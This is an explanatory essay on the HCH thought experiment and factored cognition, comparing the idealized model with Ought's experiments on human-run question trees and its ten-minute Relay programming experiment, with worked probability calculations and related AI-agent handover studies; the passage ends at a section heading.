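# How decomposition trees run by real people differ from the idealized HCH model

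## What HCH assumes about the people in the tree

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators intend. In it, a person answers a question with the help of copies of that person, each of whom can consult more copies in the same way. The questions form a tree. The person splits the original question at the top into subquestions, copies split those again, and the answers travel back up. Nobody can copy a person, so researchers have instead built trees out of ordinary people, giving each participant one small piece of a problem, and have used the results to judge how well HCH would work.

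Ordinary people are imperfect substitutes for HCH's copies of a single person. They know different things, they get tired, and some take part more than once and remember what they saw earlier. How much a human-run tree shows about HCH depends on which of these differences the model rules out and which it allows.

### The definition

In his post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in January 2016), Paul Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered this as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but said that it had plenty of problems.

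His earlier post *Implementing our considered judgment* describes the person in more detail. In it, he spends a few days on a question with all his normal tools (reasoning, programming, experiments, conversation) and an oracle that he can ask anything. *Epistemology of HCH*, an essay on the different ways of reading the concept, quotes the clause that makes the process recursive, in which the oracle returns whatever the person would have produced by "exactly the same process, starting with Q’ instead of Q". Only the question differs between copies, and most of the model's assumptions about people follow from that.

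### A small tree worked by hand

Suppose the question is whether 30 divides n⁵ − n for every whole number n. Hugh sees no direct proof, but he knows that 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, and that a number divisible by each of those primes is divisible by 30. He asks three subquestions, one for each prime.

Copy A gets the question about 2. He factors the expression into n(n − 1)(n + 1)(n² + 1) and sends back a proof that it is even, because n − 1 and n are consecutive and one of them must be even. Copy B gets the question about 3, does the same factoring, and points out that one of the three consecutive numbers n − 1, n and n + 1 is a multiple of 3. Copy C gets the question about 5, which is harder. The three consecutive factors settle the cases where n leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 5. For remainders 2 and 3, he asks two further copies, who find that n² + 1 is then a multiple of 5, since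 2² + 1 = 5 and 3² + 1 = 10. C sends back a complete proof for 5, and Hugh combines the three lemmas and answers yes.

Copies A, B and C in the six-node tree all did the same factoring because none of them could see the others' notes. The LessWrong user Vaniver, who sketched a lemma-by-lemma proof of this kind in the comments under Christiano's post, expected this repetition and thought copies might prove one useful lemma thousands of times in different branches. With real participants, the repetition can disappear because someone who works on A and later picks up C already knows the factored form, although nothing in C's context contains it.

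A tree also has to stop somewhere. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the tree is infinite and nobody in it does any work. Vaniver proposed that Hugh answer whatever he can and split only what is too complicated. Christiano conceded that when the chain of questions never ends, the definition no longer determines a single HCH. Another commenter had suggested that a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it would also satisfy the definition.

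### Why anyone cares about such a tree

HCH matters mainly because of iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training AI. In each round, a new AI learns to imitate a person who has copies of the current AI as assistants, and then replaces those assistants. HCH is roughly the ideal this process is meant to approximate. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) describes amplification as relying on people's ability to decompose complex tasks safely, and objects that human decomposition is hard to scale. It proposes training a strong AI to decompose the tasks instead.

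The bolder of supporters' two claims for the tree is about its capability. A commenter asked Christiano what the hardest problem is that ten levels of people could solve if each person had a day to think and could make ten queries. He said it was roughly like going "from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could pass around references to long documents. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. The commenter was unconvinced because one day is too short to become fluent even in calculus.

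Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, gives a longer version of the argument. A copy can make partial progress and hand it to another copy, so the tree can emulate one person thinking for a very long time. If it can emulate a person, it can emulate a team, then teams of teams, and eventually the cognitive labour of an economy the size of the United States. Zhu supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ multiplies the time by 100. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need two billion years, which an unbounded tree can supply.

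The multiplication is correct, but the conversion rates are guesses. A more serious problem is that the argument assumes a relay of short-lived copies can replace one long-lived thinker, which is the point in dispute. Zhu also acknowledges harder cases. People translate between languages with little explicit knowledge of how they do it, and a tree of people who don't know calculus would struggle to design a rocket unless it had somewhere to store what it learned.

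The other claim is that the reasoning is visible because it all passes through written questions, notes and answers. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a non-profit that ran many of the experiments with human participants, made this claim in 2018 as part of the case for factored cognition, Ought's term for solving a hard thinking task through many small, mostly independent pieces of work. He argued that a bad outcome would therefore have to emerge from a sequence of steps that people endorsed. He thought this was a much better starting point than a system judged only by its outputs, though "far from a guarantee".

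Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* raises the worry that everyone in a tree might act sensibly on what they can see while the whole computation goes wrong, because nobody sees the big picture. In Zhu's example, one group is asked to raise YouTube's revenue and proposes raising the number of views, and another group competently raises that number by counting every view three times. This could happen even if every message in the tree were perfectly readable.

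Visibility also requires each answer to depend only on the written context. When a participant relies on something she remembers from another node, part of the reasoning is missing from the record.

### The person as a function

Stuhlmüller's formal version makes that condition explicit. Call everything a person sees at a node the context, c, and whatever she does next the action, a: replying, editing her notes, or asking a subquestion. The person is then a stateless map from contexts to actions,

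a = π(c).

A separate rule turns each context and action into new contexts. For example, asking a subquestion produces two contexts, the parent's workspace with a reference to the subquestion added and a fresh workspace for the subquestion. Applying π and the rule repeatedly grows the tree.

The function π takes only the context c as input, so the action it returns can't depend on memory, the time of day or the person's identity. If the same context appears twice, the first action can therefore be used again, and Ought planned to save human labour by storing and reusing actions this way.

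To approximate π with real people, Stuhlmüller proposed showing each workspace to a different user for a short time, such as 15 minutes, so that no unobserved state could build up. This addresses the buildup but doesn't make the users alike. When he went on to treat them all as one policy, he said that the assumption of essentially identical humans was "obviously false" and that he made it to get a simpler learning problem.

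A real node is closer to a = πᵢ(c, s), where a is the answer, c is the context, i is the participant, and s is her hidden state, meaning anything outside the context that affects her answer. HCH keeps i and s the same at every node. An experimenter has to choose between using a new person at each node, which keeps s from accumulating but changes i, and using one person throughout, which fixes i but lets s accumulate.

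Ought's version is stricter than HCH about what people can remember. In HCH, Hugh remembers what he was thinking when he sent off a subquestion. The LessWrong user Rafael Harth, commenting under Christiano's post, described HCH as a family of schemes with two parameters, the human h and the thinking time t, and noted that each person's clock must stop while the subtree below them is working. Real people keep thinking while they wait. Ought considered allowing this, but preferred to bring in a new worker after each subquestion, who would have only the notes left in the workspace and no memory of the earlier thinking.

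### The assumptions one by one

| Assumption | What it requires | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | One individual, with one set of skills and knowledge, works at every node | HCH |
| Same starting state | Every copy begins as the original was before reading any question | HCH |
| No memory of other nodes | A copy does not know what other copies saw or wrote unless a message brings it | HCH |
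| Only the given context | Task information from the rest of the tree comes through the question and the answers to subquestions | HCH |
| Equal freshness | No copy is more tired or more practised than another, however large the tree | HCH |
| Very short time limits | A participant has minutes at each node | Experimenters |
| Short messages | Questions and answers must fit a sentence or two, or a fixed number of characters | Experimenters |
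| New worker after each subquestion | Only written notes survive the wait for an answer | Experimenters |

The experimenters added short sittings because these leave less room for hidden state, and Stuhlmüller expected short messages to make the work easier to automate and to close off some security vulnerabilities. HCH requires neither. Christiano's illustrations give the person a day or a few days, so a participant who fails because she could not read a passage in 15 minutes has failed at a harder task than Hugh's. The definition also doesn't specify who Hugh is, and an ordinary hired worker would produce a very different tree from an expert following a carefully prepared manual.

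### What the copies know and share

Each copy of Hugh sees little of the problem and knows nothing about the rest of the tree, but it has all of Hugh's general knowledge. It speaks his languages and has his education, so if Hugh learned to factor polynomials at school, so did all five copies in the example above. Bringing general knowledge to a node therefore fits the model. A participant departs from the model when she knows something about this particular task that her context did not give her, or things that the people at other nodes do not know.

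Researchers sometimes want participants to use less of their own knowledge than HCH allows. Stuhlmüller wanted methods that would eventually work on problems beyond the participants' knowledge, so a tree should rely on what they already know as little as possible. His example was judging whether two sentences contradict each other. A native speaker can tell by looking at them, but that method doesn't work for a language none of the participants can read. A tree whose participants judge this way may be a faithful small HCH and still reveal little about how decomposition would scale.

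The copies also share all of Hugh's private habits. If he writes "usual trick" in a subquestion, the copy who reads it knows which trick he means. The copy also knows how much detail Hugh likes in an answer, what he means by "probably", and which steps he tends to get wrong. Strangers don't know these things about each other. HCH has far more shared conventions than any group of strangers, so participants don't violate its assumptions when they settle on common ways of phrasing questions after weeks of working together. But a copy who checks another copy's work has the same blind spots.

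### Weak and strong HCH

The scheme described so far is now called weak HCH. Christiano later extended it to strong HCH. Zhu reports that most people use "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano uses it to mean the strong one.

Strong HCH adds pointers, which are references that a person can pass along without opening them. Pointers let Hugh ask why a character in a novel crashed the car, which he could not do otherwise because the novel will not fit in the question. He sends a reference to the book, and the copy who receives it opens only the pages needed to answer. Pointers can also refer to copies, so Hugh can ask a follow-up question of a copy he consulted earlier, who remembers their conversation. Zhu's account adds direct messages between copies and a shared external memory, where the people trying to design a rocket could store their calculus.

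In theory the additions make a large difference. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves that weak HCH can decide every problem in EXP, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can settle in time exponential in the length of the input. In the proof, the tree simulates the computer. A person who must report the machine's state at step i asks for its state at step i − 1 and for the contents of the neighbouring memory cells, applies one rule, and replies. Even a huge step number is short when written down, so each person's task stays small. Strong HCH can decide every problem in R, the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can decide in finite time. These results assume that people make no mistakes and already have the right procedure. They leave open whether people can find good decompositions, which the human experiments were meant to test.

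Strong HCH does, then, permit some memory. Ought treats a copy as something like a saved file, in that each message produces a new version and Hugh can return to any earlier version as often as he likes and find it unchanged. "Humans are not functional data structures", as Ought's taxonomy puts it, so a real participant can't be restored to an earlier state. Ought instead saved the workspace and let a different person continue from it. If the same participant returns, she brings everything she has seen since, including work from parts of the tree that never sent her a message.

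## How a departure from the model changes what a result means

A group of volunteers that solves a problem in fragments may have succeeded because the decomposition worked or because one of them already knew the answer. If the group fails, the problem may be impossible to split, or the volunteers may have been tired. At a real node, participant i with context c and hidden state s gives the answer πᵢ(c, s). At the same node of HCH, the answer would be π_h(c, s₀), where h is Hugh and s₀ is his state before he reads any question. A departure from the model is anything that makes these two answers differ.

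Even a fresh Hugh might not always answer the same question the same way. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows for this by treating each human response as an independent random draw in its theory of AI debate, a method in which two AI systems argue and a human judges. In HCH, π would then give the probabilities of various answers instead of a single answer, and these would be the same for every copy. A participant who remembers an earlier node breaks the independence, because her second answer depends partly on what she saw at the first.

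### Where each departure fits

| Departure | Place in πᵢ(c, s) | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of this particular task | s | Helps |
| Memory of other nodes | s | Helps, unless it spreads an early mistake |
| Learned conventions | s | Helps |
| Tiredness | s | Hinders |
| Skill | i | Helps or hinders, depending on who Hugh is |
| Clues in the wording of a question | Extra information in c | Helps when the clue is right |

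A departure helps if it makes the human-run tree do better than fresh copies of Hugh would, and hinders if it makes the tree do worse. To tell which it does, an experimenter has to decide who Hugh is. When strangers learn their first conventions, they only become more like Hugh's copies, but after several weeks on one type of reading question, a team may know ways of splitting it that Hugh would have to invent. The experimenter could argue that Hugh has had the same training, in which case the team's methods belong in s₀ and are no longer a departure. Knowing what another node in the same tree contained is a departure no matter who Hugh is.

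Differences in skill can also both hurt and help the result. A mixed crowd includes people weaker than Hugh, but it may have a chemist who can take the chemistry questions, and its members may catch mistakes that every copy of Hugh would make.

The wording of a subquestion can give away the asker's opinion. A participant who reads "Did the reviewer really like the ending?" can tell from the word "really" that the asker has doubts. HCH permits this, since a copy of Hugh would notice the clue too, probably more reliably than a stranger. But the clue misleads the experimenter into thinking that the node tested only the participant's reading of a short quotation, when the participant also had the asker's opinion.

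A time limit is not part of i, c or s. It changes the function π itself.

### Reading a success or a failure

Let H be the share of a set of problems that HCH would solve with a tree of a certain size, and R the share that real people solve with the same tree. If the helping departures add g to the score and the hindering ones take away d, then

R = H + g − d, and so H = R − g + d.

Suppose every participant has read the novel that the questions are about, nothing hinders them, and they score 80%. Then d is zero and H could be anything from 0% to 80%, because they may have answered from their knowledge of the book without any help from the tree. Suppose instead that nobody has read the novel, everyone is exhausted, and the group scores 20%. Then g is zero and H could be anything from 20% to 100%.

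A result is more informative when it is the opposite of what the departure from the model favors. If people who know the novel still fail, HCH would fail as well, because taking away their advantage can't raise the score. If exhausted people succeed, rested copies of someone equally able would too. An experimenter who can't remove every departure can still learn something by making sure the remaining ones either all help or all hurt performance. These conclusions apply only to the problems and tree size in the experiment.

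Real runs usually contain departures of both kinds. For its first group experiments, Ought (2018) wanted "a mostly persistent group of participants" who could become expert at splitting questions, and it let them discuss strategy in a chat. It also gave them about 90 seconds per node in most sessions, and came to suspect that this rush made the problems harder than necessary. It was adding "oracles", people with full background information who would directly answer the subquestions that seemed least informative. Oracles save time, but if the experimenter has misjudged which parts are easy, they also hide the places where decomposition would have failed.

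If a group like this scores 60%, HCH would have scored 45% if g is 25 points and d is 10, but 75% if g is 10 and d is 25. Ought estimated neither quantity, so both the size and the direction of the error are unknown. Ought acknowledged a similar problem in separate programming experiments. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles even working alone, which made it harder to tell whether decomposition had caused the failures.

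### What hidden state does to the record

Hidden state undermines the claim that HCH's reasoning is visible, even when it makes the answers better.

Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used question-answering to evaluate two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. Ought's software saved his actions, and these were enough to evaluate every later expression without him, including some that run forever. He then checked the saved actions by reading them as code. This worked because each action depended only on the context in front of him, not on any hidden state.

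Suppose a participant is given the quotation "two hours I won't forget" and has to judge whether the reviewer liked the film. She answers that the reviewer almost certainly hated it, because she saw the review's last line at another node, and it calls the film a disaster. Her answer is correct, but nothing in the record connects the ambiguous quotation to her confident judgment. A fresh participant given the same context might well answer the opposite, and if software reused the first participant's answer for the same quotation from a different review, that answer could be wrong.

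In this example g goes up and visibility goes down, so a good score doesn't show that the record is reliable. Tiredness also makes the record less reliable. Someone auditing a failed tree can see which answer was wrong, but may blame the wording of the question when the real cause was the participant's tiredness after three hours of work. To check for this, the experimenter can show a sample of recorded contexts to new people and count how often their answers differ from the originals. Some of the differences will come from skill or chance, so the experimenter also needs to know how often two new people disagree with each other.

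### How often someone sees two steps

Ought (2020) defines information contamination as a participant judging a step differently than she would have with no context from elsewhere in the tree. She must therefore have seen another step, and seeing it must have changed her judgment. The chance that she saw another step is easy to calculate.

Take an argument with five steps, and assign each step at random to one of 20 people. The first step can go to anyone. The second avoids a repeat with probability 19/20, the third with probability 18/20, and so on. The chance that five different people get the five steps is

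(19/20) × (18/20) × (17/20) × (16/20) ≈ 0.58,

which leaves a 42% chance that someone sees at least two steps. With 60 people the chance falls to 16%. The share of affected judgments is smaller than the share of affected trees. With 20 people, about one judgment in ten comes from someone who has already seen a different step.

Collecting several judgments per step makes repeats much more likely. If four different people judge each of the five steps, 20 people can avoid repeats only if each person judges exactly one step. Random assignment would produce that arrangement in about one in nine million trees. Even with 60 people, about 95% of trees would have a repeat.

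The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to get each step and that the assignments are independent. Software that steers people away from trees they have already worked on lowers the chance of a repeat. The chance rises when a few keen volunteers do much of the work. If four of the 20 people do half of it, the chance goes from 42% to 56% in the five-step tree with one judge per step.

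Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes an extreme case, a tree with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people. Only 22 of those assignments could go to someone new to the tree, so the other 173 must have gone to someone who had already worked on it. In some of these, the person may have been returning to their own question, which HCH allows.

These figures are upper limits on contamination through memory, because a participant may see two steps that are barely related, or forget the first before she reaches the second. Avoiding repeats also doesn't prevent clues in wording from reaching someone who has seen only one node.

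### What a mixed crowd's score measures

Suppose a question splits into three subquestions and each of those splits into three more, making 13 nodes. The final answer is right only if all 13 people are right. Half of the crowd answers correctly 99% of the time and the other half 91%, and the experimenter assigns nodes at random. The average accuracy is 95%, so the final answer is right with probability 0.95¹³, or about 51%.

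An HCH made of copies of someone who is right 99% of the time would succeed 88% of the time (0.99¹³), and one made of copies of someone who is right 91% of the time would succeed 29% of the time (0.91¹³). The crowd's 51% matches neither score, and it is too low even as an estimate of their average, 59%. It equals the score of an HCH made from someone who is right 95% of the time, but nobody in the crowd has that accuracy.

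Ought used a rule like this in its film-review experiment, accepting a claim only if judges thought every step of the supporting argument was likely to be valid. But a tree can also tolerate mistakes. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the answers it receives change. They argue that a computation relying on human judgment should be robust because people make mistakes, and suggest rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people. Ought had also turned to ensembling, which means giving the same node to several people and combining their answers, after finding that even skilled and trained participants made mistakes.

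The table gives the success rate of the 13-node tree under three rules, assuming in each case that errors are independent.

| Who answers | All 13 answers must be right | One wrong answer allowed | Majority of three people at each node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the 99% person | 88% | 99% | 99.6% |
| The mixed crowd | 51% | 86% | 91% |
| Copies of the 91% person | 29% | 67% | 74% |

Allowing one mistake narrows the gap between the two HCHs from 58 points to 32, so the same mix of people is a much bigger problem in some experiments than in others.

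Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a general measure of this sensitivity. A computation is "K-Lipschitz" if changing the human's chance of answering yes to each question by at most δ changes the computation's own chance of answering yes by less than Kδ. K can be as large as the order of T, the number of steps in the computation. In the 13-node tree, raising everyone's accuracy from 95% to 99% raises the final score by 36 points, about nine times the change in accuracy.

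The effect of a departure can grow with the size of the tree. A departure that changes the accuracy of each answer by one percentage point may be too small to notice in an experiment with 13 nodes. In a tree of 1,000 nodes where every answer must be right, someone who is 99% accurate would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts, while a perfect answerer would always succeed. An experimenter can't tell from small trees whether a departure of that size matters without also knowing how errors combine in larger ones.

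### When errors are correlated

All the skill calculations assume that mistakes at different nodes are independent and that all the nodes are equally hard. Copies of one person are especially likely to violate the first assumption because they have the same blind spots.

In the extreme case, the 91% person has a misconception that spoils every node on 9% of problems. His HCH would succeed 91% of the time instead of 29%, because his errors are concentrated in a few problems. Voting would not help him, since three copies with the same misconception would all vote for the same wrong answer. If the 99% person's errors were correlated, his tree's success rate would rise towards 99% if they clustered across nodes, but stay near 88% if they clustered only among copies given the same question.

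Voting in groups of three raises a crowd of strangers to 91% accuracy if its members make independent mistakes, but leaves copies of its best members at 88%. The crowd's diversity is then a departure from the model that improves the result, and an experimenter who attributed the improvement to decomposition would overestimate HCH.

Strangers' errors aren't fully independent either. In the film-review experiment, Ought found that judges tended to believe claims, with average ratings mostly above 50% even for claims an expert had written to be false. Memory also correlates errors, because a participant who misreads something at one node can carry the misreading to the next.

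*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Asking the same question more times reduces random error, but if people are consistently wrong about a question, the tree has to avoid it by asking different ones. The post also warns that an error rate depends on the questions used to measure it. Someone may be 99% accurate on the questions people ordinarily ask and much worse on the strange ones that a large tree can generate. A pre-test of accuracy should therefore use questions sampled from the tree.

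### Designs that separate the effects

Giving each person only one node removes the effects of memory and tiredness but not differences in skill, and it prevents the group from developing conventions through practice. It also takes many people. Ought's tree with 195 assignments could have needed nearly that many participants. A design that needs fewer people assigns each node at random either to a newcomer or to someone who has already worked on the same tree, then compares the two groups' accuracy. Randomising matters because people who choose to return may be better at the task to begin with. Returning participants may also be more practised or more tired, so comparing them with people who have done the same amount of work on a different tree helps to isolate the effect of memory.

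Another design compares one person doing the whole tree with a group of isolated people doing it. Ought proposed such a comparison when it had run only informal single-user tests. It expected a small group experiment to give inexpensive evidence about how much harder decomposition is with true isolation. The difference in scores would still combine the effects of memory and skill.

To estimate an HCH made from one particular person, an experimenter could give her a single node from each of many unrelated trees and have other people do the other nodes. She would then start each node with no memory of the rest of its tree. If she were right 97% of the time, a tree that needed all 13 of its nodes to be right would succeed about 67% of the time, provided the sampled nodes were typical and her errors independent. The contexts she worked in would still depend on how other people split questions,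 which may suit her less well than her own way.

To test what participants already know, the experimenter can run a no-context baseline, showing them the top-level question without evidence and checking whether they beat chance. Ought's film-review judges did not, so prior knowledge of the films is unlikely to explain Ought's later results. This baseline can't detect clues that first appear in subquestions lower in the tree. To check for those, the experimenter can show people individual subquestions without the supporting evidence. If they beat chance, either the wording contains a clue or they already know something relevant to that subquestion.

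Experimenters can use planted cues to measure information moving where it shouldn't. They add a false detail to one node in a randomly chosen half of the trees, for example that a film's director was ill during production, and look for its influence at nodes that should never receive it. A false detail works better than a true one because participants could arrive at a true one by good reasoning. If the detail affects answers elsewhere, the messages between nodes help to show how it got there. A mention or hint of it in those messages suggests that it spread through the written context. If the messages contain no trace of it, and the effect appears only among people who worked on the planted node, they probably carried it in memory.

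## A relay experiment in which programmers took ten-minute turns

Supporters of HCH argue that a chain of short-lived copies, each passing partial progress to the next, can do the work of one person who thinks for a long time. In autumn 2018, Ought tried something close to this in its Relay experiment. Volunteer programmers took ten-minute turns at mathematical puzzles, each continuing from the notes and code that earlier players had left. They solved four of the 40 puzzles.

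### How a turn worked

Ben Goldhaber built the web app and ran the experiment from September to November. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require both an insight and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A typical player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for the puzzles in the experiment, and the organisers expected a relay to be substantially slower.

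The first player saw only the puzzle. She had ten minutes to work on it, with a Google document for notes and a code editor in her browser. Both then went to a new player who had not seen any of the earlier work. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which Project Euler checks automatically.

Players could spend their ten minutes however they liked. Ought designed Relay to find out what strategies people would choose if they weren't required to split questions into subquestions, as they were in its other app, Mosaic. A Relay player's context, c in the notation πᵢ(c, s), was the original puzzle, the whole document and all the code, which is far more than HCH copies see when they receive a subquestion.

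### Four solutions from 40 puzzles

By December 2018, Ought had counted 98 users, 281 attempts and about 47 hours of work. A later count gave 103 volunteers and 48 hours. At ten minutes each, 281 attempts would take 46.8 hours, so Ought may have reached the 47-hour figure by assuming that everyone used the full turn.

These hours were spread thinly across the 40 puzzles. Fifteen puzzles had fewer than five attempts, so each got 40 minutes at most. One puzzle, about "step numbers", used 41 turns. The other 24 must have averaged between 7.5 and 9.4 turns each, or 75 to 94 minutes. If a puzzle takes one person an hour or more, a relay with much overhead would often have run out of players before finishing it. The 10% success rate therefore depends heavily on how many people took part, and a larger group might have solved many more puzzles.

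| Puzzle | Players or attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | Unsolved, with significant progress on the mathematics |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | Unsolved, with an answer wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | Unsolved, with substantial progress |

The relay on Prize Strings took 30 minutes, against an estimated 27 for one person. The relay on Pandigital Step Numbers used 410 minutes without reaching a solution, against an estimated 80 for one person, so 410 minutes is only a lower limit on the time it would have needed. Neither comparison is reliable, because the solo times are estimates and nobody ran a controlled comparison.

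The automatic check marked the Blancmange answer as a failure, the same result an empty page would have received. A score based on finished puzzles therefore leaves out most of what the players achieved.

### The 41-player chain and its one-line bug

Project Euler's *Step Numbers* concerns numbers like 45656, in which each digit differs from the next by one. The players had to work out how many such numbers below 10⁴⁰ contain every digit from 0 to 9.

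There are too many candidates to list, so the usual method is to build numbers one digit at a time and record which digits have already appeared in a bitmask, a row of ten on/off switches with one for each digit. Brumme (2017), in *Problem 178*, gives a short program that does this. It tracks only the state of the switches, the current digit and the number of digits left, so there are at most 1,024 × 10 × 40 = 409,600 combinations, and it finishes in under a hundredth of a second.

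The relay players' code also used a bitmask, but one line wrongly left the switch for a number's first digit off. If the rest of the program was right, this was harmless for most numbers. A number that starts with 5, for example, has to pass through 5 again to reach both 0 and 9, which turns the switch on. The program would miss only numbers that start with 9 and never return to it, such as 9876543210. Its total would be too low but plausible, so players could learn from Project Euler that the answer was wrong without knowing where the mistake was.

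Each new player had ten minutes to understand the puzzle, the method and the code, and then to find one bad line in the code. The bug was still there when the last player finished.

A ten-digit test would have caught the error. Only one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, so the program should return 1 when restricted to ten digits, but the faulty program would return 0. Writing tests for subproblems was one of the strategies that Ought thought seemed helpful in Relay. It also suits a tree, because Hugh could ask a copy for a ten-digit test without explaining the rest of the program. A failure like this one is weak evidence against decomposition, because the players didn't have to make checking a separate subproblem.

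Copies of Hugh might not have done better in the same chain. They would have found the code easier to read because they would all write it the same way. But if Hugh was prone to this mistake, later copies might also have missed it.

### Ten minutes is mostly reading

One player later described opening documents that ran to ten pages, listed everything people had tried, and gave no clear next step. A few times, reading the problem and the earlier attempts took the whole turn, and the player didn't have time to restate the problem for the next person. The player compared this to returning to your own project after a break without having left good notes.

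Suppose a puzzle takes one person 80 minutes and each relay player needs eight minutes to catch up. Each ten-minute turn then adds two minutes of progress, so the relay takes 40 turns, or 400 minutes. With 20-minute turns and the same catch-up time, seven turns would be enough. With a full day per turn, as in HCH, catching up would take up very little of each turn, so a large part of Relay's inefficiency may come from the time limit.

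The same player made the most progress when the document contained a clear next step. One puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. This was in effect a subquestion, and it worked as supporters of factored cognition would predict. Such steps weren't always available. To find a bug, for instance, a player often had to understand both the problem and the code.

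### Strangers learning to work together

Ought found that players had to resist the urge to make as much progress as possible on the puzzle itself. The group did better if each player made a small contribution and left the next one in a better position, for example by simplifying the notes or restating the problem. Players usually needed several attempts to get a feel for this.

Most players had few chances to learn the format. The 98 users averaged just under three attempts each, and a minority of them did much of the work. If 20 users had made half of the attempts, they would have had about seven each and the other 78 fewer than two. Relay therefore mostly measured how beginners perform. This is a hindering departure if Hugh has practised the format, as he presumably would have before anyone relied on HCH for something important.

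Early on, without instructions, players began to put labels in square brackets and strike through text so that later players would know which parts to read and which to ignore. In at least one document, they wrote down the idea of spending whole turns tidying up. On another puzzle, about prime triples, players spent several turns cleaning up notes and setting out next steps.

These labels brought the group closer to HCH, whose copies share conventions from the start. The labels also stayed in the document, where an auditor can see them. But a newcomer still has to spend part of a short turn working out what a pair of brackets means.

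Players also had reason to distrust the code they inherited. Ought noted that it is hard to be confident that strangers haven't introduced a bug earlier, and sometimes they had. A player could either spend her turn checking the old code or build on it unchecked. In HCH, Hugh works with copies of himself, so he at least knows how careful they are.

Skill also varied widely, and some players could not have solved these puzzles alone. Such players can make a tree fail if every answer in it must be right, but a chain can succeed because of one strong player. Suppose one player in five can have the crucial insight within ten minutes. A chain of three has a 49% chance of including such a player, and a chain of seven has a 79% chance. Copies of a typical player might never have the insight. Weak players can also break working code or fill the document with dead ends, so the mix of skills could have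 raised or lowered the number of solutions.

Prior knowledge of the puzzles could only have helped. The puzzles are public, and Brumme had posted his complete program for one of them more than a year before Relay began. The 41 players on that puzzle evidently didn't use it, but anyone who had already solved one of the other puzzles would have started her turn knowing far more than she could learn from the document.

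### Relays between identical agents

An experimenter can't give consecutive human players identical abilities, but can easily do so with AI agents. Experiments with AI agents can therefore help show how much of a relay's drop in performance comes from the format and how much from using different people.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, placed AI agents in 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. One agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In the relay version, eight fresh copies of the same model played one round each, and each copy left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. For four of the six models in the experiment, the eighth copy did about as well as the single agent had done by its fourth round. For the other two, it matched an even earlier stage. (Liu also cites an experiment in which chains of people playing video games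 learned about as fast as individuals.)

Liu then varied what was passed on. These are the scores of one strong model, out of five, on the ten worlds where the relay cost it most:

| What the next player receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| A short note written from the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A short note written from the full record of all rounds | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
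| No handover, since one agent plays throughout | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent caused no loss as long as the new copy could read the full record. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one, because observations that no single player understood were dropped before anyone could combine them.

Relay's players avoided that kind of loss by keeping everything in the document, but then they had to read it all. Tidying the document made it easier to read but risked deleting a clue that a later player would need. The AI agents had no ten-minute limit and could take in the whole record. HCH would face the same choice between long records and lossy summaries if its copies had only ten minutes, so this drawback of the format is not a departure from the model.

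In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) studied a task closer to Relay's by interrupting AI coding agents partway through real software problems and having a successor take over. A successor that was the same model and received only the files needed a median of 99 steps and solved 46% of the problems. With a log of everything its predecessor had done, it needed 41 steps and solved 52%. Even a copy of the same worker wastes effort when it inherits code without an explanation. With the log, the successor's opening prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, which would take a person roughly an hour to read. Short summaries achieved most of the same reduction, with a median of 53 steps.

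The solution rate rose much less than the effort fell. A relay experiment that records only whether people solved the puzzle would therefore miss most of the benefit of good notes, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from Relay's four solutions.

### A chain with a shared document

Relay largely didn't test the central question about HCH, which is whether people can contribute to a problem they know almost nothing about, because every player could see the original puzzle and all the earlier work. The puzzle that needed a primality test suggests that they sometimes can, but the player chose that step after looking at the document, and nobody had split it off as a separate node.

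The chain also passed the faulty line in the step-number program to everyone who worked on it afterward. In a tree, Hugh could give two copies the same subquestion, ask them to use different methods, and then compare their answers himself before relying on either. He could also have copies work on several parts of a puzzle at once, while Relay's players had to wait for one another.

Ought responded to Relay's problems by moving to small teams, whose members could get used to each other's work. It also added a chat for discussing strategy and a page where people could see which puzzles they had worked on and what happened next. These changes address the lack of practice and trust, but they add hidden state, since a player may fix a bug because of something a teammate mentioned in the chat.

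## Tree experiments with participants who kept coming back

While Relay's players passed documents along a chain, Ought also ran trees, in which each participant saw one question at a time and could ask the others subquestions. The same people came back week after week, and Ought recruited on similar terms for a much larger judging game in 2019. These experiments resembled HCH more than Relay did, but a small group that repeatedly works on the same trees inevitably learns about them.

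### Seven sessions on exam questions

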